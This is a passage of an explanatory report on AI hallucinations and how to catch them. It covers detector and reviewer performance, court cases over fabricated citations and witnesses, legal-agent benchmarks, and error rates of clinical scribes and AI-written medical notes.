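| Hallucination score from 0 to 1, answer-only instructions | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| The same, with "I don't know" invited | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors missed, answer-only instructions | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| The same, with "I don't know" invited | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Flagged errors corrected, answer-only instructions | 4% | 30% | 0% |
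| The same, with "I don't know" invited | 2% | 30% | 0% |

Correction worked far better on errors that rewording can fix, as expected when the model can already produce the right answer. Of the 14 methods, only those that supplied outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations (about 20%), and even those worked better on semantic illusions.

The detectors also gave their highest scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. Flagging an answer that already reads "I'm not sure" gives the reader no new information, but it improves the detector's results in a test that counts every wrong answer alike. Inviting models to say "I don't know" left few confabulations, and the detectors missed half of those. Results varied greatly between detection methods, so any one of them may do much better or worse than the average.

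Rewording the question is the cheapest fix an office can try, so it makes sense to do that before buying anything. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers and found that 15% concluded the model needed outside knowledge. Most of those papers had not tested whether a different phrasing, instruction or setting would remove the error.

### A second model as checker

A second model can check a draft against its source. For a contract summary, the software splits the summary into claims and asks the second model whether the contract supports each one. This can catch errors that the first model would repeat every time, as long as the second model does not misread the same passage.

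Models that check claims come fairly close to human performance when they have access to the sources. Fan and colleagues built one that fetches and reads the cited pages and papers. In 87.9% of cases, it agreed with human judgements on whether the source supported the claim, while the two human annotators agreed with each other in 92.5%. Its web searches cost about $0.11 for ten answers, plus the fee for the model.

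Without a source, a checker can rely only on its own knowledge. Xu and colleagues built a detector on a model with 14 billion weights. It classified 89% of their test items correctly, but it often missed false claims because it lacked the knowledge to recognise them. Most of the hallucinations in that test were errors that GPT-4o had inserted into correct text, so the 89% figure may not hold for errors that models make on their own.

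The detector's 89% accuracy also came from a test in which half the items were hallucinations, and its flags would be less reliable where errors are rare. Suppose it screens 1,000 summaries, 20 of them false, and classifies 89% of each kind correctly. It would flag 18 false summaries and 108 sound ones, so only one in seven flagged summaries would be false, and someone would have to check all 126.

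Asking a model to check its own answers takes fewer resources but is less effective. Huang and colleagues tested self-correction and four other fixes that require no retraining. None of the five removed more than about 8% of the near-certain errors while preserving at least 97% of the right answers, and repeated self-correction turned some right answers into wrong ones.

A stronger model can also adjust a weaker model's token probabilities while the weaker one writes. Chakrabarti did this at points where the two models' predictions diverged sharply, and it cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74%. An office that can afford to run the stronger model throughout might do better to use it to write the summary.

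### Human review and over-reliance

The value of human review depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches, though offices often describe review only as a person approving the output or not. That share has to be measured, because experiments have found detection rates from excellent to very poor.

People often follow automated advice when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the most experienced were right about 46% of the time and the least experienced about 20%.

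People watch an automated system less closely when its reliability is constant. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave volunteers a simulated flying task while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. The volunteers noticed about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it kept changing. The problem largely disappeared when they had only the gauges to watch, which is a reason not to have a paralegal check summaries between phone calls.

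Rare errors are also harder to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage scans. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The exact rates won't carry over to reading contracts, but a similar effect is plausible.

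These findings suggest why a better model can make its reviewer less careful. A paralegal who finds a false clause in a summary every morning keeps checking for more. If she finds one only every two months, an hour of careful checking usually turns up nothing, and each clean summary gives her another reason to trust the next.

A better model will often still be worth having. With the miss rates from the baggage experiment, cutting the error rate tenfold, from 10% to 1%, reduces the rate of errors that get through about fivefold, from 1.6% to 0.3%. But more errors can also get through with a better model. If a model errs in 2% of summaries and the reviewer catches 90% of the errors, errors get through in 0.2% of summaries. If a new model errs in 1% and the reviewer catches only 60%, errors get through in 0.4%, twice as many.

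### Making review work

Reviewers should check claims against the source rather than judge the prose. A useful layout for a contract summary puts each term beside the clause it cites, with a link to the page. If the summary says the contract has no notice clause, there is no clause to cite, so the reviewer has to search the contract herself.

Checking sources properly is slow. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students extract and check the claims in ten answers about research papers. The work took around ten hours for a little over 120 claims, or roughly five minutes per claim. Contracts are easier to read than research papers, but an office should time its own reviews before assuming they will be quick.

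Seeded errors, like those planted to test graders, can also measure reviewers' attention in daily work and help maintain it. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags. An office can plant false clauses in a few drafts each week, tell reviewers about the practice, and remove any seeds they miss before the drafts go out. It needs many seeds, because if reviewers catch 40 of 50, their true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The seeds take up some of the reviewers' time, and any that the office forgets to remove become real errors.

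Sampling takes less time. A second person rechecks a random selection of approved summaries, which shows how many errors are getting through but catches only those in the sample. This may be enough review for work in which an error does little harm.

The office can write rules in advance for when a summary must go to someone more senior or back to a person to write, and these rules should not depend on whether the reviewer feels uneasy. For example, a summary goes to a lawyer if a term has no supporting quotation, if two models disagree about the term, or if the office has never tested that type of contract. If reviewers start catching a smaller share of seeded errors, the office should also make a change, such as shortening shifts.

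Automatic checks can help reviewers by concentrating the errors. Take 1,000 contracts, of which 100 have handwritten changes. With the error rates from the earlier test, the model's drafts would include about 10 false summaries of those and 12 of the other 900. Suppose writing a summary takes a paralegal an hour and checking one takes 20 minutes. The catch rates here are invented:

| Step | False summaries not yet caught | Added labour |
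|---|---|---|
| The model drafts all 1,000 summaries | 22 | None |
| Paralegals write the 100 for contracts with handwritten changes | 12 | 100 hours |
| Software rejects 20 drafts with quotations it can't find, 4 of them false, and paralegals rewrite them | 8 | 20 hours |
| A second model flags 50 drafts, 6 of them false, and a reviewer catches 5 of the 6 | 3 | 17 hours |

The whole process takes 137 hours and leaves three false summaries, apart from any errors the paralegals make. If a reviewer with an 80% detection rate checked all 1,000 drafts instead, she would need 333 hours and miss four or five false summaries. Staying alert should also be easier for the reviewer of the flagged pile, because about one in eight of those drafts is false, compared with about one in 45 of all drafts.

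More than three false summaries will remain if the same clauses mislead both models and the reviewer. No one will have flagged them, so the office should also have someone recheck a random sample of the 830 drafts that passed every automatic check.

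## Legal work

A contract summary may go unchecked for years, but opposing lawyers read a court brief within weeks. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and each citation tells the reader where to find the decision. Opposing lawyers look up the citations in the hope of finding a mistake, and judges may do the same. In one child-welfare case, the Arkansas Supreme Court itself discovered that it could not locate cases cited by a lawyer who had asked Microsoft's Copilot for case law to support her argument.

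An invented case is about as clear an example of hallucination as any occupation offers, because a case either exists or it doesn't. Responsibility for the error is also clear, because a lawyer signs the brief. But legal research is prone to this kind of error, because citations consist of names and numbers that are hard to guess, and a lawyer who asks for a case that supports her argument assumes that there is one.

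### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known example, from 2023, is Mata v. Avianca. A man was suing an airline over an injury, and the airline asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim. His lawyers had trouble finding federal precedents through their limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, with quotations.

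When the other side and the court questioned these cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. As Damien Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, and penalised them for defending the fake cases as well as for citing them. He fined them and their firm $5,000, and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

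Asking ChatGPT for a copy of a case could not confirm that the case was real, because a model that invents a case can also invent its text. Searching for the names in a legal database would have exposed the fabrications in minutes.

### What the database of court decisions counts

In 2025, Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually invented citations. It excludes mere accusations, apart from some decisions where AI use remained unconfirmed, and is not meant to cover every fake citation.

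Charlotin's list of AI hallucination cases grew from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). But the quarterly totals fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

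The decline may be real, but it is probably smaller than it looks, because the fourth quarter was only a little more than half over and decisions reach the list late. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the list had only 690 in mid-December 2025. Even allowing for the last two weeks of that year, Charlotin must have added well over a hundred of the older cases afterwards. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

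Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted 1,492 US cases. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the download. Only 116 of the 587 led to a professional sanction, and many cases in the database ended with a warning.

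None of these figures is a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The count also depends on whether somebody noticed the error and a judge wrote about it. The count could fall because models invent fewer cases, because lawyers check more, or because the remaining errors are harder to spot.

The closest figure to a hallucination rate in legal filings comes from a study by Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park, described in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). They examined millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid case citations. About 6% of citations were defective every year, including the years before chatbots.

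This result does not show that models invent few cases. Many of the defects are presumably slips such as a wrong page number, and a small number of invented cases could easily go unnoticed among them. If AI had added one fake case per thousand citations, the share of defective citations would have risen only from 6.0% to 6.1%. Sobel, Liu and Park stress how hard it is to tell hallucinations from human error at scale.

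Charlotin's list has the same problem, since the entry for the AI tool is "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 US lawyer cases that Vaquill counted. In one case from January 2026, Charlotin records that a non-existent citation came from Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service, and the court declined to punish the lawyer who relied on it. Sobel, Liu and Park argue that courts should not treat a citation error differently because a machine made it. That seems right for the reader of a brief, who is equally misled either way, but a firm choosing a tool still needs to know where its errors come from.

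### A murder appeal with invented witnesses

A brief can contain invented facts as well as invented law. In New Mexico, the lawyer Stephen Aarons handled Oscar Renee Sandoval's appeal after Sandoval was sentenced to life for murdering the mother of his children. Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". He later said he had not understood how much AI could hallucinate, according to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

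Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that the New Mexico Supreme Court found four nonexistent witnesses in the defence brief, including an "Officer Michelle Amarillo". The brief also attributed testimony to real people who had never given it, some of it about the shooter's clothing and appearance. One of them supposedly testified that Sandoval had threatened him, a false accusation against the lawyer's own client. The brief also misrepresented two of the court's earlier decisions.

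The court ordered Aarons to explain, and heard him on 21 August 2026. He admitted that he had checked neither the facts nor the law before signing. He had not told Sandoval about the errors or the proceedings against himself. Justice C. Shannon Bacon said lawyers' reliance on hallucinations was "an above-the-fold story every single day" and asked whether Aarons watched the news.

In September all five justices held Aarons in contempt. They fined him $5,000, referred him to the state's disciplinary board and barred him from appearing before them until any proceedings there end. They also struck every brief in the appeal and appointed the public defender's office to represent Sandoval, who now has to wait for new briefs because Aarons skipped a check.

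Searching for the citations would have exposed the fake cases in Mata, but it could not have found these witnesses, because testimony appears only in the trial record. Aarons gave the model a transcript, but it still produced statements that the record did not support. Searching the transcript for exact quotations, as with contract summaries, would probably have exposed many of them. He prepared the summary when he took the case in 2025, so the episode is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It is still good evidence of what happens when nobody reads the record.

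### The duty to verify

Lawyers had a duty to check their filings long before language models. Under Rule 11 of the US federal rules of civil procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her position. Judge Castel applied this rule in *Mata v. Avianca* when he wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Appeals courts have since quoted that line to lawyers (Nadia Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

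In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association explained how lawyers' ethical duties apply to generative AI. Lawyers remain responsible for what they file, whichever tool produced it, and managers must set clear policies for their firms. Vaquill notes that the opinion doesn't require a fixed amount of checking, because the amount needed depends on the tool and the task.

Courts have added their own rules, which differ. Florida now requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring everyone to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked its output, but decided against the rule, as eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't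 as Bad* (2026) reports. Some courts forbid generative AI altogether. Lawyers' professional rules do not apply to people who represent themselves, but Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* notes that judges can still sanction these litigants.

Another certificate may not change much for lawyers, since Aarons had already signed a brief he hadn't checked. A rule like Florida's seems more useful for people without a lawyer, who can learn from it what to check.

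Penalties depend heavily on what a lawyer does once someone finds the error. In Fletcher v. Experian (2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit said something similar in Lnu v. Blanche, where it fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law the cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup. The sums in that case totaled $110,204, the largest amount for a US lawyer on Vaquill's list.

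Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing were false and removed the quotation marks, but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. He led his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm's AI policy and training for over 200 staff had not prevented the error. The court made him pay $2,500 himself but did not punish the firm.

Fines of this size are a weak reason to check. In US lawyers' cases that list a dollar amount, the median was $3,000. A careful check that takes three hours costs a lawyer $1,200 if she could have billed that time at $400 an hour. If she risked only a $3,000 fine, checking would save her money on average only if the chance of being fined for skipping it were above 40%. The risk of suspension or of losing clients is a much stronger incentive. Much of the harm also falls on others. Erin Lagesen, chief judge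 of Oregon's Court of Appeals, has described filings with fabricated authority as "a significant drain on court resources", according to the Oregon Judicial Department.

### Research tools with retrieval

Legal research companies saw retrieval, which supplies the model with real documents, as the remedy for invented cases. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims on three products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They compared these with GPT-4 without retrieval.

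The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so that they could not pick questions by the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, such as whether a later court had overturned a decision. Thirty asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers then checked the law and the citations in the answers by hand.

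In the study, an answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, meaning it cited a source that did not support its claim. For example, an answer would be misgrounded if it correctly stated that the US constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited Miranda v. Arizona, a case about police questioning. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

This definition is much stricter than the sellers' promise. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it named a real case that another judge had decided. The link worked, so the citation was free of hallucination in the narrow sense. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to open and understand the source to notice them.

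Each product hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less than GPT-4 did. Westlaw's tool hallucinated the most, at 33%, and 42% of its answers were accurate. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% accurate and about 17% hallucinated. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. Among complete answers, the hallucination rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and over 40% for Ask Practical Law AI. A lawyer who relied on the 17% figure would therefore trust a complete answer from Ask Practical Law AI far too much.

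These results are for old systems. The companies launched all three products between October 2023 and January 2024, and Westlaw's appeared to run on GPT-4. The questions deliberately included known weak points, so even then the rates did not represent ordinary legal research. People still quote the rates in the present tense, as UNC Law Library did in June 2026, but they should not be used to decide about a current tool.

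The warning about the label "legal" is less dated than the numbers. In United States v. Farris (2026), a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel for a faulty brief, and the court said that tools from trusted legal companies still carry the risk of hallucination. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed that her AI platform was connected to Westlaw and checked its own citations. The platform was not connected to Westlaw, and non-existent authorities appeared in eight filings. A firm should find out whether a product searches a legal database, verifies citations, or only writes text.

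### Current models on legal assignments

The best current measure is the Legal Agent Benchmark, which covers whole assignments. Harvey, a company that makes AI for law firms, released it in May 2026. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) explain in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* that each task imitates a request from a partner to a junior lawyer. The model gets an instruction, about fifty words on average, and a folder of documents, some of them irrelevant. It has to produce work that is ready for review.

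In one example task, a buyer plans to acquire a fictional software company for $458 million. The model must find every contract whose terms change when the company gets a new owner, judge the risks, and write a memo for the board. Experts planted nine legal issues in the documents and wrote 57 criteria for the memo. For one criterion, the model must point out that an exclusive licence would stop being exclusive after the sale. The task counts as complete only if the memo meets all 57 criteria. Grupen and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a report covering eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, since one missed risk could change the price of the deal.

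Artificial Analysis runs its own version on 120 private tasks, five from each of 24 areas of law. Harvey's studies had found that hallucinations strongly influenced which outputs lawyers preferred, so version 1.1 added a hallucination check. Three models act as judges: GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. A task earns the share of judges who find that the work meets every criterion, so two out of three gives two thirds of a point. If the work contains a material hallucination, the task earns nothing. Artificial Analysis currently lists these results, among others:

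| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (max) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 | $7.33 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 | $3.43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | $39.84 |

Astra for Law has the highest score on the list and almost never hallucinates on these tasks. Its rate of 0.03 per task means about four material hallucinations across all 120 tasks. Even if each one reduced the score on a task from full credit to zero, removing them would raise the overall score only to about 24%. The model loses the other three quarters of the credit by missing criteria.

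A model can meet 94.4% of the criteria and still fail most tasks because each task has so many. The public version of the benchmark has about 60 per task. If the private tasks are similar and misses were independent, the chance of meeting all 60 would be:

0.944^60 ≈ 0.03

The actual score is several times higher than it would be if misses were independent, so the misses must cluster in some tasks and leave none in others. If they were independent, a model would need to meet about 98.9% of the criteria to complete half the tasks.

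Hallucination matters much more for Muse Spark than for Astra, which meets fewer of the criteria. If Muse Spark's 1.68 material hallucinations per task were distributed randomly across tasks, only about 19% of its tasks would be free of them, and its score could not exceed that. The same calculation for Claude Fable 5.2 gives 47%, far above its actual score of 7.2%, so missed criteria also lower its score.

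Work that fails a task can still be useful. A partner may be glad to receive a memo with 54 of the 57 points, provided she can find the other three. But the memo does not identify contracts that the model overlooked, so she may have to go through the folder again. The hallucination check also compares the work with the documents in the folder, so it provides little evidence of how often a model would misstate case law that it had to find itself.

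The first version of Harvey LAB-AA, from July 2026, had no hallucination check and used a single judge, so its results are not comparable with later ones. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) put Claude Fable 5 first at 14.2%. Even without a penalty for hallucinations, 13 of the 28 models completed no tasks.

### Which legal tasks can bear error

Lawyers can tolerate many errors when brainstorming. Suppose a lawyer wants to argue that a notice clause is invalid and asks a model for ten possible grounds. If four are worthless, she loses a few minutes, because she would research any promising idea before using it. The risk comes from copying an idea into a draft along with the case the model cited for it. She can avoid this by asking for arguments without citations and then searching a legal database for cases.

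Document review can tolerate a moderate amount of hallucination if the firm measures it. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over its relevant documents. If a model sorts 50,000 emails and marks 5,000 as relevant, each one it wrongly marks takes a reviewer about a minute to reject. Nobody reads the other 45,000, so the firm should check a random sample of them. If a sample of 300 contains nothing relevant, the model has probably missed relevant emails in less than 1% of that pile, but that could still be up to 450 emails. The firm should compare this error rate with that of its human reviewers. Confidential messages between lawyer and client need a stricter check, because the firm can't make the other side forget what it has read.

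A memo advising a client must be almost free of hallucinations. The client may sign a lease or reject a settlement because of it, and no opponent or judge will look up its citations. A misread case could go unnoticed until the client loses money. Charlotin's list covers court decisions, so it doesn't show how often such memos contain hallucinations. The lawyer's own check is often the only one, and it should be as careful as the check of a brief, even though no court will enforce it.

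Court filings allow the least room for error, and the duty to verify them does not shrink as models improve. Even if a model invented only one citation in 10,000, a lawyer would still have to check that hers were real. Like some other duties, this one applies whatever the result of the break-even formula, which she can use only to judge whether the model is worth using after including the work of checking.

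Much of that check takes little effort. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that Hicks writes for, offers software that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. Lawyers can use a citator, a service that tracks later decisions, to see whether a court has overturned a case. Hicks recommends reading carefully to check whether a real case supports the point, since errors increasingly occur there. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports the Fifth Circuit's observation in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or statements of law. At five minutes per citation, reading the relevant passages for a brief with 30 citations takes two and a half hours, a small part of the time saved if the model spared the lawyer two days of drafting.

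Even that check would miss some faults. Hicks cites tests by Harvey in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Every citation in such a brief can be sound, so only a lawyer who knows the case would see what is wrong with it.

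## Clinical work

Opposing lawyers search a brief for mistakes, but nobody reads a patient's record that way. Much of what a clinical note contains was also spoken only once, in a closed room, so there may be nothing to look it up in later. Other clinical tasks have better sources to check against:

| Task | What settles the truth | Who would notice an error | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing and summarising a visit | The recording, if the clinic keeps it | The clinician who signs the note, or the patient | Within minutes, or not for years |
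| Answering a patient's message | The patient's record and current medical guidance | The clinician who sends the reply | Before sending, or after the patient has acted on it |
| Suggesting a diagnosis | The patient's actual condition | Whoever sees the later test results | Hours to years |
| Recommending a dose | Prescribing references, and facts such as the patient's weight | The pharmacist | Usually before the patient takes the drug |
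| Coding a bill | The clinical record and the catalogue of codes | Billing software or an insurer's auditor | Seconds for a code that doesn't exist, months for a wrong one |

### Errors in notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) examined notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of 25 primary care consultations, in which doctors saw actors playing patients. GPT-4 wrote a note for each consultation under 18 different set-ups, which gave 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

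| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of the 191) | 286 (17% of the 1,712) |

Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was much more likely than an omission to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A clinic that checked only for hallucinations would therefore miss most of the major errors.

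The 1.47% is a share of sentences, and a note had about 29 sentences, so if the hallucinations were spread at random, about 35% of the notes contained at least one. That is closer to the result of *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025), which found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Most of those errors were fairly harmless, with an average score of 0.57 on a harm scale that went up to 7, but three had the potential for permanent harm or worse. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for such research, reports that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

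The instructions given to the model made a large difference. With one version, 25 notes had 4 major hallucinations and 24 major omissions. With a revised version, which asked for important negative findings and allowed "unknown" as an answer, there was 1 major hallucination and there were 10 major omissions. But when Asgari and colleagues had the model list the facts first and write the note from that list, there were 25 major hallucinations. All these figures come from a 2023 model, and every author worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-writing product.

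### Speech that nobody spoke

Before a model can summarise a medical visit, other software has to transcribe it, and that software can also invent things. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, and that 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they added violence or implied a false authority. Inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses. Medical visits have many pauses, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

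Newer software still has the problem. Barański and colleagues played recordings without speech to a later version, Whisper large-v3, and it produced text for 40.3% of them, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 87% for the same version on a different set of recordings, and reduced it to 27% by adjusting the model's internal activity. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three more recent recognisers produced text for 25 to 29% of noise clips, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own system.

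None of these figures is a rate for medical visits, which are mostly speech, but the results do show that the fault can be reduced. Before buying a product, a clinic can also test it cheaply by playing it a few minutes of audio from an empty consulting room and checking whether it writes any text, all of which would be false.

### Scribes in use

Many clinics now use ambient scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note. The most detailed audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), put 142 consultations, some recorded and some written for the study, through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. One AI model searched the notes for errors. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each important error it flagged, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error survived this process in 31.3% of the notes.

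Some of the errors would be easy to miss. One scribe turned Cetraben, a skin cream, into cetirizine, an antihistamine. Two scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. When a doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately corrected himself, two scribes recorded the splint as fitted. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but a scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin.

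The scribes had no patient records, which in many clinics would have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. Two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, reviewed 33 of the remaining errors and agreed that all but one were errors. In the same sessions, they also reviewed 13 rejected candidate errors and judged all of them genuine, which suggests that the count is low by a clinician's standard.

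Fox and colleagues then measured how much the count depended on the reviewer's instructions. For a fifth of the notes, they told one of the reviewing models to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, instead of refuting whatever it could. The share of notes found to have an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. When a hospital compares two sellers' published error rates, the difference may therefore come from how the notes were reviewed rather than from the products.

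Studies of AI scribes in daily use have mostly measured outcomes other than errors. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarises a randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues of two scribes, both of which improved some measures of burnout but continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies. The trial covered 48,349 visits with a scribe, but it measured errors by surveying the physicians, who could report only those they had noticed. *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (Yesil Science, 2026) describes a tool built into hospital records that doctors found easy to use although it regularly invented clinical details. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review which found that health systems measure whether clinicians like their scribes but neglect whether the notes are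 safe. Clinicians may like a scribe because it saves them time, even if its notes contain errors.

### Notes written by clinicians

Clinicians' own notes have errors too. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier count of about one error and four omissions per human-written note. They conclude that their best set-ups did better, but they compare the model's major errors with human errors of every severity. With minor omissions included, the 25 notes the model wrote under their revised instructions had 84 omissions, or 3.4 each, close to the human figure of about four. When clinicians in their study wrote notes from the same kind of transcript, they invented slightly more than the model and left out less.

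Other comparisons favour the clinicians. Fox and colleagues cite a study by the maker of an AI scribe, in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians'. They also cite a 2026 study in which 30 blinded raters compared notes by eleven AI scribes and eighteen people on five standard cases, and scored the human notes higher on every aspect of quality. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes averaged 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and a model's averaged 4.52.

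On this evidence, AI scribes write somewhat worse notes than clinicians who are taking care. Few of these studies tested clinicians at the end of a long day, who may take less care. It is disputed whether scribes only have to match clinicians, but even to apply that standard, hospitals need to know the error rate of the notes their own staff write under ordinary pressure, and most have never measured it.

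### False details already in the record

A model can also pass on a false statement already in the record. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 short patient cases, each written to include one made-up laboratory test, physical sign or disease. It counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the made-up detail, which happened in 66% of cases on average. An instruction designed to prevent this lowered the average to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature made no significant difference.

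A newer model did worse without the instruction and much better with it. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 adopted the planted detail in 65% of runs, and in 7.67% when instructed to guard against such details. The model could evidently recognize most of the time that a test did not exist, but it often failed to do so unless prompted. A hospital that buys a finished product should therefore ask what instructions the seller has built in.

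These cases were designed to mislead the models, and real records seldom mention diseases that don't exist. But the errors in real records may be harder to catch because they look ordinary. In a study described in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, researchers added one false recommendation to real hospital discharge notes, such as advice to drink cold milk for patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus. Several of the nine models accepted that advice. A model with good medical knowledge could have rejected it, but medical knowledge alone wouldn't reveal that a record wrongly lists a patient as allergic to aspirin.

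Missing information can have a similar effect. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that a student at Carnegie Mellon University asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini medical questions without the images the questions referred to. The models invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases, apparently from assumptions about patients of that age, sex or background. Software can prevent this by checking that the image is attached.

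### Messages, doses and bills

The evidence on model-drafted messages to patients is limited and old. A 2024 article on MDedge, a medical news site, cites a study at the University of California San Diego in which doctors spent more time on messages when a model drafted the replies. If drafts save no time, checking them properly is a greater burden than it appears, because the doctor gains no time in return. A reply about clinic opening hours needs only a glance, but one that tells a patient to stop taking a drug needs to be checked against the record, since the patient will probably act on it and has no way to verify it.

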